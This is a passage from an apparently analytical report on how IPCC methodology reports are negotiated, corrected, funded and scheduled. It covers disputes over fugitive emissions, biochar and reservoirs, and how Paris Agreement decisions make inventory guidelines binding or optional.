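The committee cannot impose a correction either. If the authors, co-chairs and bureau still cannot agree, the IPCC publishes a "Contested Erratum", a statement signed by the Chair that describes the claimed error and leaves the matter to a later assessment. The original authors can therefore block a correction, but not a public notice of the dispute. A correction to the Overview Chapter also needs the approval of the Panel, or of the IPCC's Executive Committee if the Panel delegates the decision, because governments agreed on that text.

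### How long a report takes

The *Refinement* went through the same stages more quickly:

| Stage | 2019 *Refinement* | Short-lived forcers report |
|---|---|---|
| Panel agrees on outline | October 2016 | August 2024 |
| First author meeting | June 2017 | March 2025 |
| Expert review | December 2017 to February 2018 | January to February 2026 |
| Last date for new research | 25 June 2018 | 24 August 2026 |
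| Government and expert review | July to September 2018 | 31 August to 25 October 2026 |
| Final government review | January to March 2019 | March to May 2027 (planned) |
| Panel adopts and accepts | May 2019 | Second half of 2027 (planned) |

The *Refinement* took 31 months from outline to acceptance. The short-lived forcers report will take 35 to 40 months if the Panel accepts it in the second half of 2027. The bureau chose 190 authors and review editors for the *Refinement* from 328 nominations, and 187 remained by March 2019 (IPCC, 2019). Kranjc's figure of more than 280 experts probably includes contributing authors, whom the bureau does not select.

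The two reports differed more in how long they took to reach an outline. For the *Refinement*, the bureau concluded in August 2014 that the 2006 Guidelines were sound but needed updating in places, and the Panel agreed on an outline 26 months later. The short-lived forcers report took more than five years to get from mandate to outline, partly because the Panel assigned it to its seventh work cycle, which began only in July 2023. The subject was also newer to the task force, which had to decide what to count before it could write the methods.

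The cutoff date for new research also means that a method is somewhat old when it appears. The *Refinement* left out studies from the last ten and a half months before its acceptance. For the short-lived forcers report, the gap will be between ten and sixteen months. The delay matters little for estimating emissions from cattle but more for a technology that changes quickly.

### Control over time and money

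Once the authors start work, governments can comment on the chapters but cannot rewrite them. They can still delay a report without disputing its figures, because the Panel also decides its budget and the date of the plenary that will consider it. In May 2026, Shermanau still listed the plenary date for the short-lived forcers report as unconfirmed.

Governments can disagree for a long time about when the IPCC should finish its main assessment reports. Some want the next three finished in 2028, in time for the Paris Agreement's second global review of progress. Others want to spread the work over 2028 and 2029 and think that matching the review's schedule would politicise the science (Bomzan, 2026, *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December*). The Panel suspended its October 2026 meeting in Addis Ababa without a decision on the timetable or the budget.

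When the IPCC resumed its talks online in December, it agreed on a budget for 2027 but again postponed a decision on the AR7 timetable, according to Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026). The budget pays for methodology reports, including the one on short-lived forcers and another on carbon dioxide removal, which *Update from the IPCC Task Force on National Greenhouse Gas inventories (TFI)* (Enoki, 2026) also lists for 2027. Without an agreed budget, the dispute over the timing of other reports could have delayed both.

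## Disputes between governments and authors over content

Under IPCC procedures, the authors have the final say over the chapters of a methodology report, and governments negotiate only the Overview Chapter. Several recent disputes show how far this division holds when a government dislikes what the authors wrote. The Panel meets in closed sessions, so most of the evidence comes from the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, whose writers attend and report what each country said.

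### Oil, gas and coal

The *Refinement* that the Panel considered in Kyoto in May 2019 contained new guidance on fugitive emissions, the gases that escape from mines, wells and pipelines. The main text covered oil and gas exploration (drilling to find and test deposits), but the authors had put their material on coal exploration in an appendix.

According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, Saudi Arabia at first only asked questions, about emission factors that came from a single source or country and about the new exploration guidance. An author replied that the guidance gave countries more ways to report but did not add any duty to report. On the Saturday, Saudi Arabia objected to the energy section after delegates had gone through all of it. With support from Iran and Algeria, it said that coal emits much more than oil and gas and that the report treated them inconsistently.

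The authors said the evidence justified the difference, because they put a source in the main text only if public data existed for a range of production types. Coal also lies at different depths from oil and gas, so coal drilling causes no blowouts from which researchers could measure escaping gas. Saudi Arabia answered that the oil and gas studies also had low confidence levels, and asked the authors to move the oil and gas guidance to an appendix as well.

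Norway, the United States, China and others urged delegates to respect the authors' judgment. Saudi Arabia pointed out that such respect had not stopped delegates from changing other parts of the report. For example, the authors had already given way that week on biochar, a soil additive.

Informal talks ran from Saturday into Sunday and produced a compromise on coal only. The authors moved some of the coal material, including an equation, from the appendix into the main text. One author told the meeting that the literature was so thin that emission factors for coal exploration were only a matter of expert opinion. The move is defensible because an equation can be sound without reliable numbers to put into it, but on Saturday the authors had given the lack of data as their reason for using the appendix, and no new study had appeared since.

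The authors did not give way on oil and gas. Eduardo Calvo, a co-chair of the task force, told delegates that the underlying report could not be negotiated, and offered to record the objection under Principle 10(b), the IPCC's rule for cases where consensus fails. Canada mentioned the error protocol as another option. Saudi Arabia, with Iraq, Algeria, Syria, Egypt and Iran, at first opposed using Principle 10(b) because it considered its objection scientific. It eventually let the section pass on condition that the Panel record its objection.

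Delegates then argued over the wording of the Panel's decision. Saudi Arabia wanted the decision to state its objection. Germany, the United Kingdom, Japan and others replied that the objection would appear in the meeting report. Delegates settled on a reference to Principle 10(b), with its full text in a footnote. The session closed at 11:15 on Sunday night, more than five hours late.

Saudi Arabia's complaint about this outcome was reasonable, because under Principle 10(b) a scientific objection belongs in the report itself. An inventory compiler reading the oil and gas chapter would be unlikely to see the meeting record, and so would not learn that several governments doubted the chapter's evidence. But the authors kept their text, even though six governments worked together to remove it.

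### Biochar, reservoirs and costs

Biochar is charcoal made by heating plant matter with little oxygen. Farmers can dig it into the soil, where part of its carbon stays for a century or more. The authors had written a tier 1 method for estimating this storage, with a table of default values for the share of carbon that remains after 100 years.

With such a method, a country could claim a removal without any measurements of its own. Suppose farmers add 10,000 tonnes of biochar to their fields, 80 per cent of it is carbon, and the default share remaining is also 80 per cent. Multiplying by 44/12 converts carbon to carbon dioxide:

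10,000 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 44/12 ≈ 23,500 tonnes of carbon dioxide

Under the proposed tier 1 method, a government could subtract the carbon that biochar stores in soil from its national total. Germany doubted that a tier 1 method could estimate how stable biochar is in different soils, and wanted periodic checks. India said that biochar's effect on mineral soils was still uncertain. The responsible author first agreed to delete the table rows for biochar made at uncontrolled or unspecified temperatures. After informal talks, the authors moved the whole tier 1 method to an appendix. The Overview Chapter now mentions only tier 2 and tier 3 methods for biochar.

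Germany thus obtained for biochar what Saudi Arabia failed to obtain for oil and gas. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin stresses that the authors agreed to the changes made in Kyoto and remain responsible for the report. That formally distinguishes the two cases, but agreement at the end of a long week doesn't prove that the authors were persuaded. The effects on inventories also differ, because dropping the biochar default makes it harder for a country without its own data to claim a removal, whereas dropping the oil and gas guidance would have made it easier to leave out real emissions.

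The dispute over flooded land began with the Panel's instructions. Reservoirs give off carbon dioxide and methane as drowned plants and soil decay, but the land may have emitted some gas before the dam was built. In October 2016 the Panel told the authors to develop a method for "factoring out what would happen if the land had not been converted", and they did. For example, if a reservoir emitted 100,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent a year and the marsh beneath it used to emit 30,000, the method would count 70,000 tonnes.

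Russia, the United States, France, Italy and Finland objected in Kyoto that an exception for reservoirs would be inconsistent with the rules for forests and fields, because the Guidelines count every emission from managed land as caused by people. The United States added that nobody can observe what would have happened without the dam. Calvo replied that the co-chairs' job had been to make sure the authors followed the mandate. Sergei Semenov, a vice-chair of another IPCC working group, answered that a scientific body could not let a bureaucratic error override a scientific point. Norway wanted delegates to trust the authors, and Brazil warned against setting a precedent of changing a mandate afterwards.

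Authors and delegates agreed on a compromise in a smaller group. Countries estimate the full 100,000 tonnes, and they may also give an indicative figure for the part that people caused. Governments limited the authors' freedom at both the start and the end of the process. The Panel prescribed an approach in 2016, and in 2019 many of the same governments argued that it was unsound. If the 2016 outline had left the approach open, the authors could have settled the matter on the evidence. A similar argument in Kyoto, over emissions from wildfires and other natural disturbances, also ended with an optional extra estimate.

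Governments were less willing to compromise over the cost of using the *Refinement*. Besides the request for a note on money and training, Saudi Arabia offered a weaker version, saying only that the authors had not assessed such costs. Delegates rejected this and similar wording from Calvo. New Zealand argued that the subject was outside the report's scope and that the *Refinement* was for compilers, not policymakers. The session report included both views. That seems the right place for them, since costs don't determine whether a method is correct, though they do affect which countries can use it. Thelma Krug, then a vice-chair of the IPCC, told reporters that developing countries mostly lacked underlying data, not the ability to follow the Guidelines.

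Most of the *Refinement* caused no such disputes. Delegates passed the waste and industry volumes without changes. The disputes were mainly about oil and gas, which matter greatly to some economies, and about land, where the method determines how much of the carbon that nature releases or absorbs a country must count or may claim.

### Carbon removal from the sea

Governments can also keep a method out of a report before the writing starts. The IPCC's other methodology report for 2027 covers technologies that remove carbon dioxide from the air or capture it at factories and power stations for use or storage. The inventory task force proposed seven volumes. By February 2025 governments had broadly agreed on the first five and part of the sixth. The seventh, on removing carbon dioxide directly from water, was still in dispute when the Panel met in Lima in October.

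Seawater absorbs carbon dioxide from the air. Alkalinity enhancement adds alkaline substances so that the water can absorb more. Direct ocean capture extracts carbon dioxide from the water, which then absorbs more from the air. Some versions work inside desalination or wastewater plants, where operators can measure what goes in and out, while others spread material in the open sea, where measurement is much harder.

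*Summary of the 63rd Session of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change* (Templeton, Botchwey and Davenport, 2025) reports that Belgium, France, Germany, Palau and several others opposed the volume because they doubted whether the technologies were effective, scalable, legal and safe for the environment. Saudi Arabia wanted the report to cover every removal technology that experts recognise. Supporters argued that people already use some of these technologies and that the IPCC should set common standards for measuring them to prevent the spread of "fragmented and unverified approaches". They also said that a report on inventories should be neutral about technology.

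The supporters' argument is strong for emissions, since the Guidelines contain methods for coal-fired power stations without recommending them. A method for removals, however, allows a government to subtract tonnes from its total and so gives it a reason to use the technology. The opponents could therefore reasonably worry about the effect of publishing one. But only one of their four objections, the doubt about effectiveness, concerns whether experts can measure the removal. Legality and environmental harm are questions for other bodies, and Belgium's remark that including the technologies would have sent the wrong signal was also about policy.

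The Panel dropped the seventh volume. In exchange, it agreed to hold an expert meeting on alkalinity enhancement and direct ocean capture, and to add to the report as needed during the next assessment cycle. The decision set no date for the meeting. When Saudi Arabia asked whether the 2026 budget would include it, the IPCC's chair, Jim Skea, said that someone would first have to bring a proposal to the next session. The current cycle's final report is due by late 2029, so an agreed method is unlikely before the 2030s. Until then, a country that removes carbon by either technique will have no IPCC method for counting it.

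The United States had more success with hydrogen in Sofia a year earlier, when governments agreed to cover it, though only in an appendix. In both cases governments decided the matter in the outline, before there was any text for authors to defend as scientifically sound.

### The timetable for the climate science reports

The Panel's longest dispute is over the deadline for the three main volumes of its seventh assessment, which cover climate science, impacts and adaptation, and ways to cut emissions. The volumes contain no inventory methods, but they share a budget and a plenary with the methodology reports. Governments disagree about whether to finish them in time for the second global stocktake, the Paris Agreement's review of progress, which ends at the COP33 climate summit in late 2028.

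According to Basu (2026), in *IPCC breaks budget deadlock, but impasse over its report timeline continues*, the small island states, the least developed countries and many developed countries want the volumes in time for the stocktake. Saudi Arabia, Russia, India, China and Kenya want more time, which they say would allow better science and wider participation. In Lima, India also argued that the stocktake is outside the IPCC's business and that no rule requires the Panel to meet the stocktake's deadline.

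Both sides say their timetable is better for poorer countries. Templeton and colleagues report that Kenya called a realistic schedule "a great equalizer", because small ministries struggle to review one long draft after another. Luxembourg and others replied that a longer schedule would make it harder for a wide range of people to take part as unpaid authors. Neither argument is obviously wrong. The dispute itself is unusual, since the Panel agreed on a schedule with little difficulty in each of the previous two cycles.

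In Addis Ababa in October 2026, negotiators reduced the choices to four, which Bomzan lists:

| Option | Climate science | Impacts and adaptation | Cutting emissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | May 2028 | July 2028 | September 2028 |
| 2 | May 2028 | September 2028 | February 2029 |
| 3 | May 2028 | April 2029 | July 2029 |
| 4 | April 2028 | July 2028 | October 2028 |

Options 1 and 4 would deliver all three volumes before COP33. But the stocktake's technical phase ends in June 2028, and under every option only the volume on climate science would be ready by then. The other two could at best inform the political talks at the end of the year.

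Because the Panel decides by consensus, the governments that wanted more time could get it without winning this argument, as long as it ran past the deadline. According to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) on the Addis Ababa session, Skea said in April that the volumes could appear by the end of 2028 only if the Panel chose a timetable before the end of 2026. Carbon Brief also reports that the Panel failed to choose one in Addis Ababa, for the sixth time, and will try again in Singapore in March 2027. If Skea's estimate was right, the governments that wanted all three volumes in 2028 can no longer get them by then.

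### Control through the budget

The dispute over dates spread to the budget because a budget pays for particular meetings in particular years. In Lima, Saudi Arabia asked the Panel to delete the lines taking note of the forecasts for 2027 and 2028, saying they would prejudge the timetable. The IPCC's legal officer advised that the Panel should take note of the forecasts and did not need consensus to do so. Delegates still spent much of the last day on the point before adding a footnote stating that the forecasts did not prejudge future activities. The Panel approved full funding for 2026 only, though Skea had said that everyone considered planning one year at a time the "worst option".

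The Addis Ababa session then ended without a budget for 2027. Carbon Brief's December *Q&A* (2026) quotes a post by Fabrice Lambert, a Chilean delegate, explaining that without an agreed budget the secretariat may not spend even the money it already has. Author meetings and routine office work would have stopped. Any government that can block consensus can therefore halt the authors' work without disputing any of their findings.

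Governments avoided this on 4 December by agreeing on a partial budget for 2027, which Skea called a "severe compromise". The IPCC said in a press release that work could continue on all planned reports. Robert Vautard, who co-chairs the working group on climate science, called the release "misleading" because the work would go on under very difficult conditions.

Few African governments took part in this decision. More than 30 had warned the secretariat about unreliable electricity, poor internet connections and time differences. A negotiator from Chad told Carbon Brief that fewer than ten had managed to join. Such an agreement meets the Panel's consensus rule, but it is weak evidence of what the absent governments would have accepted. Long in-person sessions cause a similar problem. In Lima, Antigua and Barbuda complained that an earlier meeting had overrun and the Panel had taken decisions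 after most delegations had left.

Governments have also disputed what the record of the meetings should contain. In Lima, the Panel could not approve the reports of its two previous sessions. Saudi Arabia objected to naming countries and to phrases that indicated how much support a view had, while Germany, France and Chile wanted each statement attributed to the country that made it. This matters for the inventory reports because the promise of a place in the record persuaded Saudi Arabia to let the oil and gas section pass in 2019. If governments cannot agree on what the record should contain, they may be less willing to accept a place in it as a compromise.

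### The withdrawal of the United States

President Trump's January 2026 order to leave the IPCC takes an active delegation out of these meetings. In Kyoto the United States supported the authors on oil and gas, opposed the note on costs and tried to remove every reference to factoring out. In Sofia it insisted on including hydrogen. Because it has both supported and pressured the authors, the effect of its absence on the content of future reports is hard to predict.

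American scientists can still write for the IPCC, since authors do not need a nomination from their own government. It is less clear who will pay for their time and travel if federal agencies stop.

The loss of money is easier to foresee. The United States was for decades the largest single donor to the IPCC's trust fund, which depends on voluntary contributions. The fund was already in difficulty before the order. In Lima, the secretariat reported a shortfall of 1.7 million Swiss francs for 2025, and the Panel noted with concern that annual contributions were falling ever faster. By November 2026, scientists working on the new reports had published an open letter about the shortage of funds and the missing timetable (Berwyn, 2026, *Global Science Panel Hits Roadblocks Ahead of COP31 Climate Summit*). The withdrawal makes the shortage worse, but it did not cause the deadlock over the 2027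 budget. The United States had no part in linking that budget to the timetable, and other donors could not have ended the deadlock by giving more, because the secretariat may not spend money without the Panel's agreement.

### Why governments rarely change the numbers

No government in these disputes got the authors to replace a default value with one it preferred. The nearest case is biochar, where the authors removed a set of defaults from the main text. A default rests on published measurements, and a delegate who wants a different one has to produce better measurements. Governments have also used the outline of a report, the choice between main text and appendix, the date of a plenary and the size of a budget in these disputes, and no comparable test applies to any of them.

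Such decisions can still change the figures that countries report, so politics affects the results even though the authors control the numbers. If a source has no agreed method, many countries will leave it out, which has the same effect as an emission factor of zero. Moving the biochar default to an appendix had a greater effect on what a country without its own data could claim than a small correction to the default would have had.

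*Hybrid Management* (2001), the political scientist Clark Miller's study of the climate convention's scientific advice body, SBSTA, argues that international politics has no settled border between science and politics. Organisations working between the two therefore have to keep combining scientific and political elements, separating them again and redrawing the line. Earlier scholars had described the border as stable. The Kyoto meeting fits Miller's description. The authors moved the coal equation to satisfy objectors on the same weekend that Calvo said the report could not be negotiated. He was setting a limit on what the authors would concede, rather than describing a rule that everyone had followed all week, and most governments supported that limit.

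In *Refining national greenhouse gas inventories* (2020), Leehi Yona and colleagues argued that the Guidelines do not equip most countries to compile good inventories, and called for faster updates and more systematic use of the published data. Better evidence would also strengthen the IPCC authors' position in the plenary. The IPCC authors held firm on oil and gas, where they considered the science robust, but conceded on coal exploration and biochar, where they had less evidence.

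## How a treaty decision makes a method binding

The duty to use an accepted methodology report comes from a reference clause, which is treaty text that requires a method by referring to a document outside the treaty. The climate treaties contain four such clauses. None names an edition of the Guidelines, so a treaty body has to specify the edition for each clause by decision.

### The four reference clauses

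Two clauses of the convention leave the choice of methods to the COP. Article 4.1(a) covers every party's inventory, and Article 4.2(c) covers the calculations Annex I Parties make to show they are limiting their emissions. Neither clause mentions the IPCC, so the COP could have taken its methods from another organisation. It chose the IPCC's at its first session, in Berlin in 1995.

Article 5.2 of the Kyoto Protocol is more exact. It requires methods that the IPCC has accepted and that the COP agreed upon "at its third session", which was the Kyoto conference. The COP confirmed the Revised 1996 Guidelines there, so governments knew which methods would be used to count emissions against their limits. The article also provides for adjusting a country's figures if it uses other methods.

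Article 13.7(a) of the Paris Agreement requires every party to provide an inventory that uses "good practice methodologies" accepted by the IPCC and agreed upon by the CMA. Like the Kyoto Protocol, it requires both approvals, but it sets no date for the second, so the CMA can agree on a new method at any session. It also drops Kyoto's rule that a revised method applies only to targets adopted after the revision.

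The clause requires approval from both the Panel and the CMA, so the Panel cannot impose a method on the parties, and the CMA cannot use the clause to impose one that the Panel has not accepted. A government that dislikes a method has two chances to stop it. In the Panel it has to argue with the authors about evidence, but in the CMA it only has to withhold its agreement.

### Paragraph 20 of the Paris reporting rules

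The parties to the Paris Agreement chose an edition in Katowice in December 2018. Their decision, numbered 18/CMA.1, has an annex with the detailed reporting rules, and paragraph 20 of the annex, in the text that the UNFCCC published, deals with three documents:

- Each party "shall use" the 2006 Guidelines.
- Each party "shall use any subsequent version or refinement" that the CMA agrees upon.
- Each party "is encouraged to use" the 2013 Wetlands Supplement, an IPCC report on emissions from drained, rewetted and coastal soils.

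The word "refinement" probably referred to the 2019 *Refinement*, which the IPCC accepted five months after the decision. A refinement creates no duty unless the CMA agrees to it, a condition that is easy to overlook. C2ES's *Assessing the Mandate for MPG Review* (2026), a paper from an American climate policy institute, leaves it out when summarising the rule as a duty to use the 2006 Guidelines "or its subsequent refinements".

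The COP first encouraged Annex I Parties to use the Wetlands Supplement in November 2013, a month after the IPCC accepted it. Five years later, the parties to the Paris Agreement encouraged all parties to use it but still did not require them to.

The "shall" in paragraph 20 applies to which IPCC guidelines a country uses. Paragraph 21 uses a weaker phrase, "should make every effort", for the choice of tier for key categories.

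### Fixed and current references

A reference clause can point to a fixed edition or to whichever edition is current. Suppose a treaty requires an African country with a million low-yielding dairy cows to use the IPCC's default factor, which the *Refinement* raised from 46 kilograms of methane per cow to 62. If the clause names the 2006 edition, the country reports 46,000 tonnes until the parties change the clause. If the clause points to the current edition, the country's figure would have risen to 62,000 tonnes in May 2019, when the Panel accepted the *Refinement*, without any decision by the parties.

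If a treaty decision cites a fixed version of a method, governments know what they have promised, but the method becomes outdated. Citing whichever version is current keeps the method up to date but transfers power to whoever publishes it. The climate treaties and the IPCC also have different members. The European Union, for example, is a party to all three treaties but not a member of the IPCC.

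An automatic clause would probably change the Panel as well. Delegates in Kyoto and Sofia were reassured that a report creates no duty by itself. That would no longer be true, and delegates would have a reason to fight over every default.

Paragraph 20 combines the two types. It sets the 2006 edition as a minimum and requires Parties to follow later editions only once the CMA agrees to them, which takes an ordinary decision and no ratification. In Warsaw in 2013, the COP had used a narrower version for Annex I Parties. That rule, in UNFCCC's *Report of the Conference of the Parties on its nineteenth session* (2014), requires the 2006 Guidelines and "any supplementary methodologies agreed by the COP".

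The weakness of the hybrid is that the CMA has no obligation or deadline to consider a new edition. If the parties do nothing, the 2006 Guidelines stay in force.

### The editions and their delays

The table gives the year the Panel accepted each edition and the year from which countries had to use it. The earliest decisions used "should" rather than "shall", so the early dates mark when the COP told parties to use an edition without strictly obliging them to.

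| Edition | Accepted | Required from | For whom | Delay in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 Guidelines | 1994 | 1995 | Annex I Parties | 1 |
| Revised 1996 Guidelines | 1996 | 1997 | Annex I Parties (from 2002, developing countries "should" use them) | 1 |
| Good practice guidance | 2000 | 2003 | Annex I Parties | 3 |
| Good practice guidance for land use | 2003 | 2005 | Annex I Parties | 2 |
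| 2006 Guidelines | 2006 | 2015 | Annex I Parties | 9 |
| 2006 Guidelines | 2006 | End of 2024 | All Paris parties (the least developed countries and small island states report at their discretion) | 18 |
| 2013 Kyoto supplement | 2013 | 2015 | Annex I Parties with Kyoto limits for 2013 to 2020 | 2 |
| 2013 Wetlands Supplement | 2013 | Not required | All parties encouraged | None set |
| 2019 *Refinement* | 2019 | Not required | Any party may use it | None set |

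The delays were short for the editions that governments needed for Kyoto. The guidance of 2000 and 2003 added detail to the 1996 edition, and Annex I governments wanted it in place before their emissions limits took effect in 2008.

Under Kyoto's rule on revised methods, the 2006 Guidelines came too late to count towards the limits for 2008 to 2012. An inventory covers emissions up to about two years before its due date, so the inventories due in April 2015 ran to 2013, the first year of Kyoto's second round of limits. That was the natural point to switch to the 2006 Guidelines.

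Under the Warsaw decision, Annex I Parties had to use the new rules from 15 April 2015 only if the convention's secretariat had delivered an upgraded version of the program in which they file their tables. If the upgrade was late, they could file their tables late by the same amount of time.

A method's legal date can differ from the date a country actually adopts it. The United States' *Matters related to the fulfillment of the Article 13 mandate*, a submission to SBSTA, reports that the country formally finished moving to the 2006 Guidelines in 2015 but had done so in practice much earlier. The United States still used the 1996 method for one source, the burning of crop residues in fields, as the rules on national methods allow.

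For nine years, the two groups of countries had different official editions. Annex I Parties had to use the 2006 Guidelines from 2015, while the older instruction to developing countries still named the 1996 edition. In Amon's Austrian figures, for example, the newer edition gave an estimate about 8 per cent higher for the same cattle in 2011.

### What happened to the 2019 *Refinement*

The case for making the *Refinement* binding was weaker from the start, because the Panel did not present it as a new edition. Gillenwater (2020), in *Should I use the new IPCC GHG Inventory Guidelines?*, explains that it was "not politically acceptable" to replace the 2006 Guidelines. Gillenwater, who helped write the report, compares the result to an elaborate amendment. Compilers need both documents, because they use the new section for some topics and the old one for others. When a reader asked whether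 someone could merge the two, as the European Commission does with amended EU laws, Gillenwater agreed that someone should but said the IPCC had no mandate to do it.

SBSTA met in Bonn in June 2019, a month after the Panel accepted the *Refinement*. The parties' main task on inventories was to design the tables and software for the Paris reports. According to UNFCCC's *Report of the Subsidiary Body for Scientific and Technological Advice* (2019), they also asked governments to describe their experience of moving to the 2006 Guidelines. Their conclusions on this item do not mention the *Refinement*, but they stress that the work was technical and had to stay consistent with the 2018 rules, which left little room for adding a new edition.

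In September 2020, Gillenwater expected all countries to eventually use the *Refinement* for their Paris reports, but noted that this would require a CMA decision. The CMA had planned to settle the tables that November, but it did not meet until the Glasgow conference, which began on 31 October 2021.

Negotiators mark disputed wording with square brackets. UNFCCC's *Methodological issues relating to the enhanced transparency framework for action and support* (2021), a Glasgow draft from the early hours of 11 November, has many around paragraphs on tables, flexibility for developing countries and money. The sentence on the *Refinement* has no brackets of its own and is already in its final wording. The parties had apparently settled it while they were still arguing about almost everything else. The draft doesn't show which governments would have preferred stronger wording.

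The final text, paragraph 28 of decision 5/CMA.3 in UNFCCC's *Report of the Conference of the Parties serving as the meeting* (2022), notes that parties "may use on a voluntary basis" the 2019 *Refinement*. The verb "notes" matters as much as "may". Elsewhere in the same decision, the parties "decide" on rules. If they had decided to agree upon the *Refinement*, the second "shall" of paragraph 20 would have required every party to use it.

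The sentence changed little in practice. Parties could already use national methods consistent with the 2006 Guidelines, and a commenter on Gillenwater's article, who worked with inventory teams in developing countries, wrote that several of them had already used the *Refinement*. The sentence probably mainly protects inventory compilers from reviewers who object to the newer factors.

The *Refinement* still appears to be optional, seven years after the Panel accepted it. UNFCCC's (2026) report on SBSTA's June 2026 session lists two methodological topics, an online data tool and emissions from fuel for international transport. The main outcomes of the COP31 conference in Antalya, Turkey, in November 2026 concern other subjects, such as support for workers in the energy transition and aid after climate disasters (Carbon Brief, *COP31*, 2026).

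### The legal force of a treaty decision

A treaty binds a state because the state has consented to it, usually by ratification, but states do not ratify the decisions later made under it. *International Climate Change Law* (2017), a textbook by the lawyers Daniel Bodansky, Jutta Brunnée and Lavanya Rajamani, states the general view that a treaty body's decisions do not legally bind the parties unless the treaty gives the body that power. Whether a particular decision binds them therefore depends on the treaty clause it was made under and on the decision's own wording.

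Inventory methods pass both tests. Article 13.7(a) obliges each party to use the methods that the CMA agrees upon, so the obligation comes from the treaty that states ratified, and the decision only supplies its content. Paragraph 20 also uses the mandatory "shall". The International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, similarly found in its July 2025 advisory opinion on climate change that treaty decisions can create binding obligations where the treaty provides for this. It also found that such decisions can count as agreements between the parties on how to interpret the treaty.

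Much of the rest of the annex has a less certain legal basis. Article 13.13 instructs the CMA to adopt common rules for reporting but does not expressly oblige parties to follow them. A government could argue that the rule on estimating uncertainty, for example, is only guidance, even though it too uses the word "shall". That argument would be much harder to make about the 2006 Guidelines.

Legal force is also only one of the things that make a rule effective. In *The Legal Character of the Paris Agreement* (2016), Bodansky distinguishes whether a rule is binding from whether anyone can enforce it. The duty to use the 2006 Guidelines is binding, but Paris reviewers who notice a breach can only recommend an improvement. Brunnée argued in *COPing with Consent* (2002) that treaty bodies do much of the lawmaking under environmental agreements through decisions that no state formally ratifies,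 so a theory based only on formal consent misses a good deal. The *Refinement* fits this view, since some governments used it even though it is not binding.

Rajamani's *The 2015 Paris Agreement* (2016) sorts the agreement's provisions into hard obligations, soft obligations and provisions that create no obligation. C2ES relies on it in stating that the agreement's reporting and review duties are legally binding. Paragraph 20 mixes these types, since it requires use of the 2006 Guidelines but only encourages use of the wetlands guidance.

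### Why "may" is the usual compromise

The parties to the convention have never agreed on a voting rule, so they apply draft rules of procedure without one and decide by consensus. A determined objection from even a few governments is normally enough to stop a decision. In Antalya, a proposed political declaration failed after the EU, the UK and several climate-vulnerable countries rejected it, according to Carbon Brief. *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision* (Chatterjee and Kung, 2026) reports that the parties also could not agree on changing how they take decisions. That item moved to the next session's agenda.

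Under this rule, each government compares a proposal with what happens if there is no decision. For inventory methods, no decision means that the 2006 Guidelines remain compulsory. A government that expects a new edition to raise its reported emissions, or to overload a small ministry, is better off with no decision than with one that uses "shall". A decision that uses "may" lets that government ignore the new edition and gives governments that want to use it a clear right to do so, so nobody has a strong reason to object and the decision passes.

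The compromise also weakens later demand for a stronger rule. Once the governments most eager to use the new methods can do so, their remaining reason to press for "shall" is that it would improve other countries' figures. That benefit is spread across all parties, while the burden of changing methods falls on particular ministries.

If the parties cannot find even a weak compromise, a technical question can stay open for years. In June 2019 they failed to finish work on the greenhouse gas data interface, an online tool for searching the reported figures, and postponed it to the next session. In June 2026 they again failed to finish and postponed it.

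Parties can still agree to "shall" by consensus, as they did for the 2006 Guidelines in 2013 and 2018. The 2018 agreement, reached in Katowice, was part of a larger bargain. Developing countries received flexibility on several of the stricter requirements, the least developed countries and small island states could report at their discretion, and the parties asked the Global Environment Facility, an international fund, to help pay for the reports. Governments also had six years before the first reports were due. The parties attached no comparable package to the *Refinement*.

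### The case for delay and its cost

The strongest practical reason for delay is that reporting with a method also requires tables that match its categories, software to fill them in, and trained reviewers. Decision 5/CMA.3 asked for a test version of the new reporting tools by June 2023 and the final version by June 2024, six months before the first deadline. As in 2015, countries could report late if the software was late. C2ES notes complaints that the tools' late release made the first round of reporting less efficient. Changing editions again before that deadline would have made these problems worse.

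Many administrations were also new to the 2006 Guidelines. Of the 66 developing countries whose first reports UNFCCC (2025) summarised, 47 used at least one flexibility provision, and some found the requirements hard to meet because they lacked data. Countries had submitted 140 first reports by November 2026, according to UNFCCC's *Presidency-led Party-driven cover decision* (2026), a draft that the parties never adopted. Dozens of countries had therefore still not reported nearly two years after the deadline.

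The United States reported in its submission that switching to the 2006 Guidelines required no new staff and no significant extra money, and that clearer instructions made some of the work more efficient. This is weak evidence that the switch would be as easy for other countries, because American compilers had already adopted many of the methods from the 2000 and 2003 guidance, and the United States was trying to persuade others to switch.

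Gillenwater observes that governments also prefer not to have the guidelines change too often, because the numbers behind the negotiations would then keep changing. Under the Paris rules, a country must update the reference level for its target whenever it recalculates its inventory, which limits the problem but does not remove it.

An invented country has ten million low-yielding dairy cows in both 2010 and 2030. Calculated with the 2006 default, its emissions were 50 million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent in 2010, and it promised to cut them by 10 per cent by 2030. It reaches 45 million tonnes and meets the target exactly. The *Refinement*'s default adds 16 kilograms of methane per cow, or about 4.5 million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, to both years. This raises the 2010 figure to 54.5 million tonnes, the target to about 49.0 million and the 2030 figure to 49.5 million, so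 the country misses its target by about half a million tonnes. If it had promised a fixed ceiling of 45 million tonnes, it would miss by 4.5 million.

Delay affects some parts of an inventory more than others. The *Refinement* changed no methods for burning fuel in power stations, buildings or vehicles. Tinus Pulles, a coordinating lead author of the energy volume of the 2006 Guidelines, commented on Gillenwater's article that these estimates need little more than school chemistry. In the invented inventory with the million dairy cows, power stations, traffic and heating made up 82 per cent of the total, and none of those estimates would change. Using the older edition does most harm to estimates of methane from oil and gas, livestock and waste, and of the carbon in soils and forests. These sources can make up most of a poor farming country's total.

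Comparability is a poor argument for the present rule, though governments often cite it as a reason for keeping one edition. If every country had to use the 2006 Guidelines, their figures would be broadly comparable but share the same outdated defaults, while requiring the *Refinement* would make the figures both comparable and better. With one edition compulsory and the other optional, two neighbours with identical herds can report 46,000 and 62,000 tonnes of methane and both comply. Each must explain its choice, but someone who looks only at the totals will not see the reason. The option also lets a country avoid the *Refinement* if using it would raise its reported emissions.

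Software and training justify some of the delay but cannot account for all of it. The parties could have decided in Glasgow to make the *Refinement* compulsory from the second round of Paris reports, due on 31 December 2026. That would have given compilers and programmers five years, compared with the 37 months between the Glasgow decision and the first deadline, but the parties did not agree to set a date.

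### The review due by 2028

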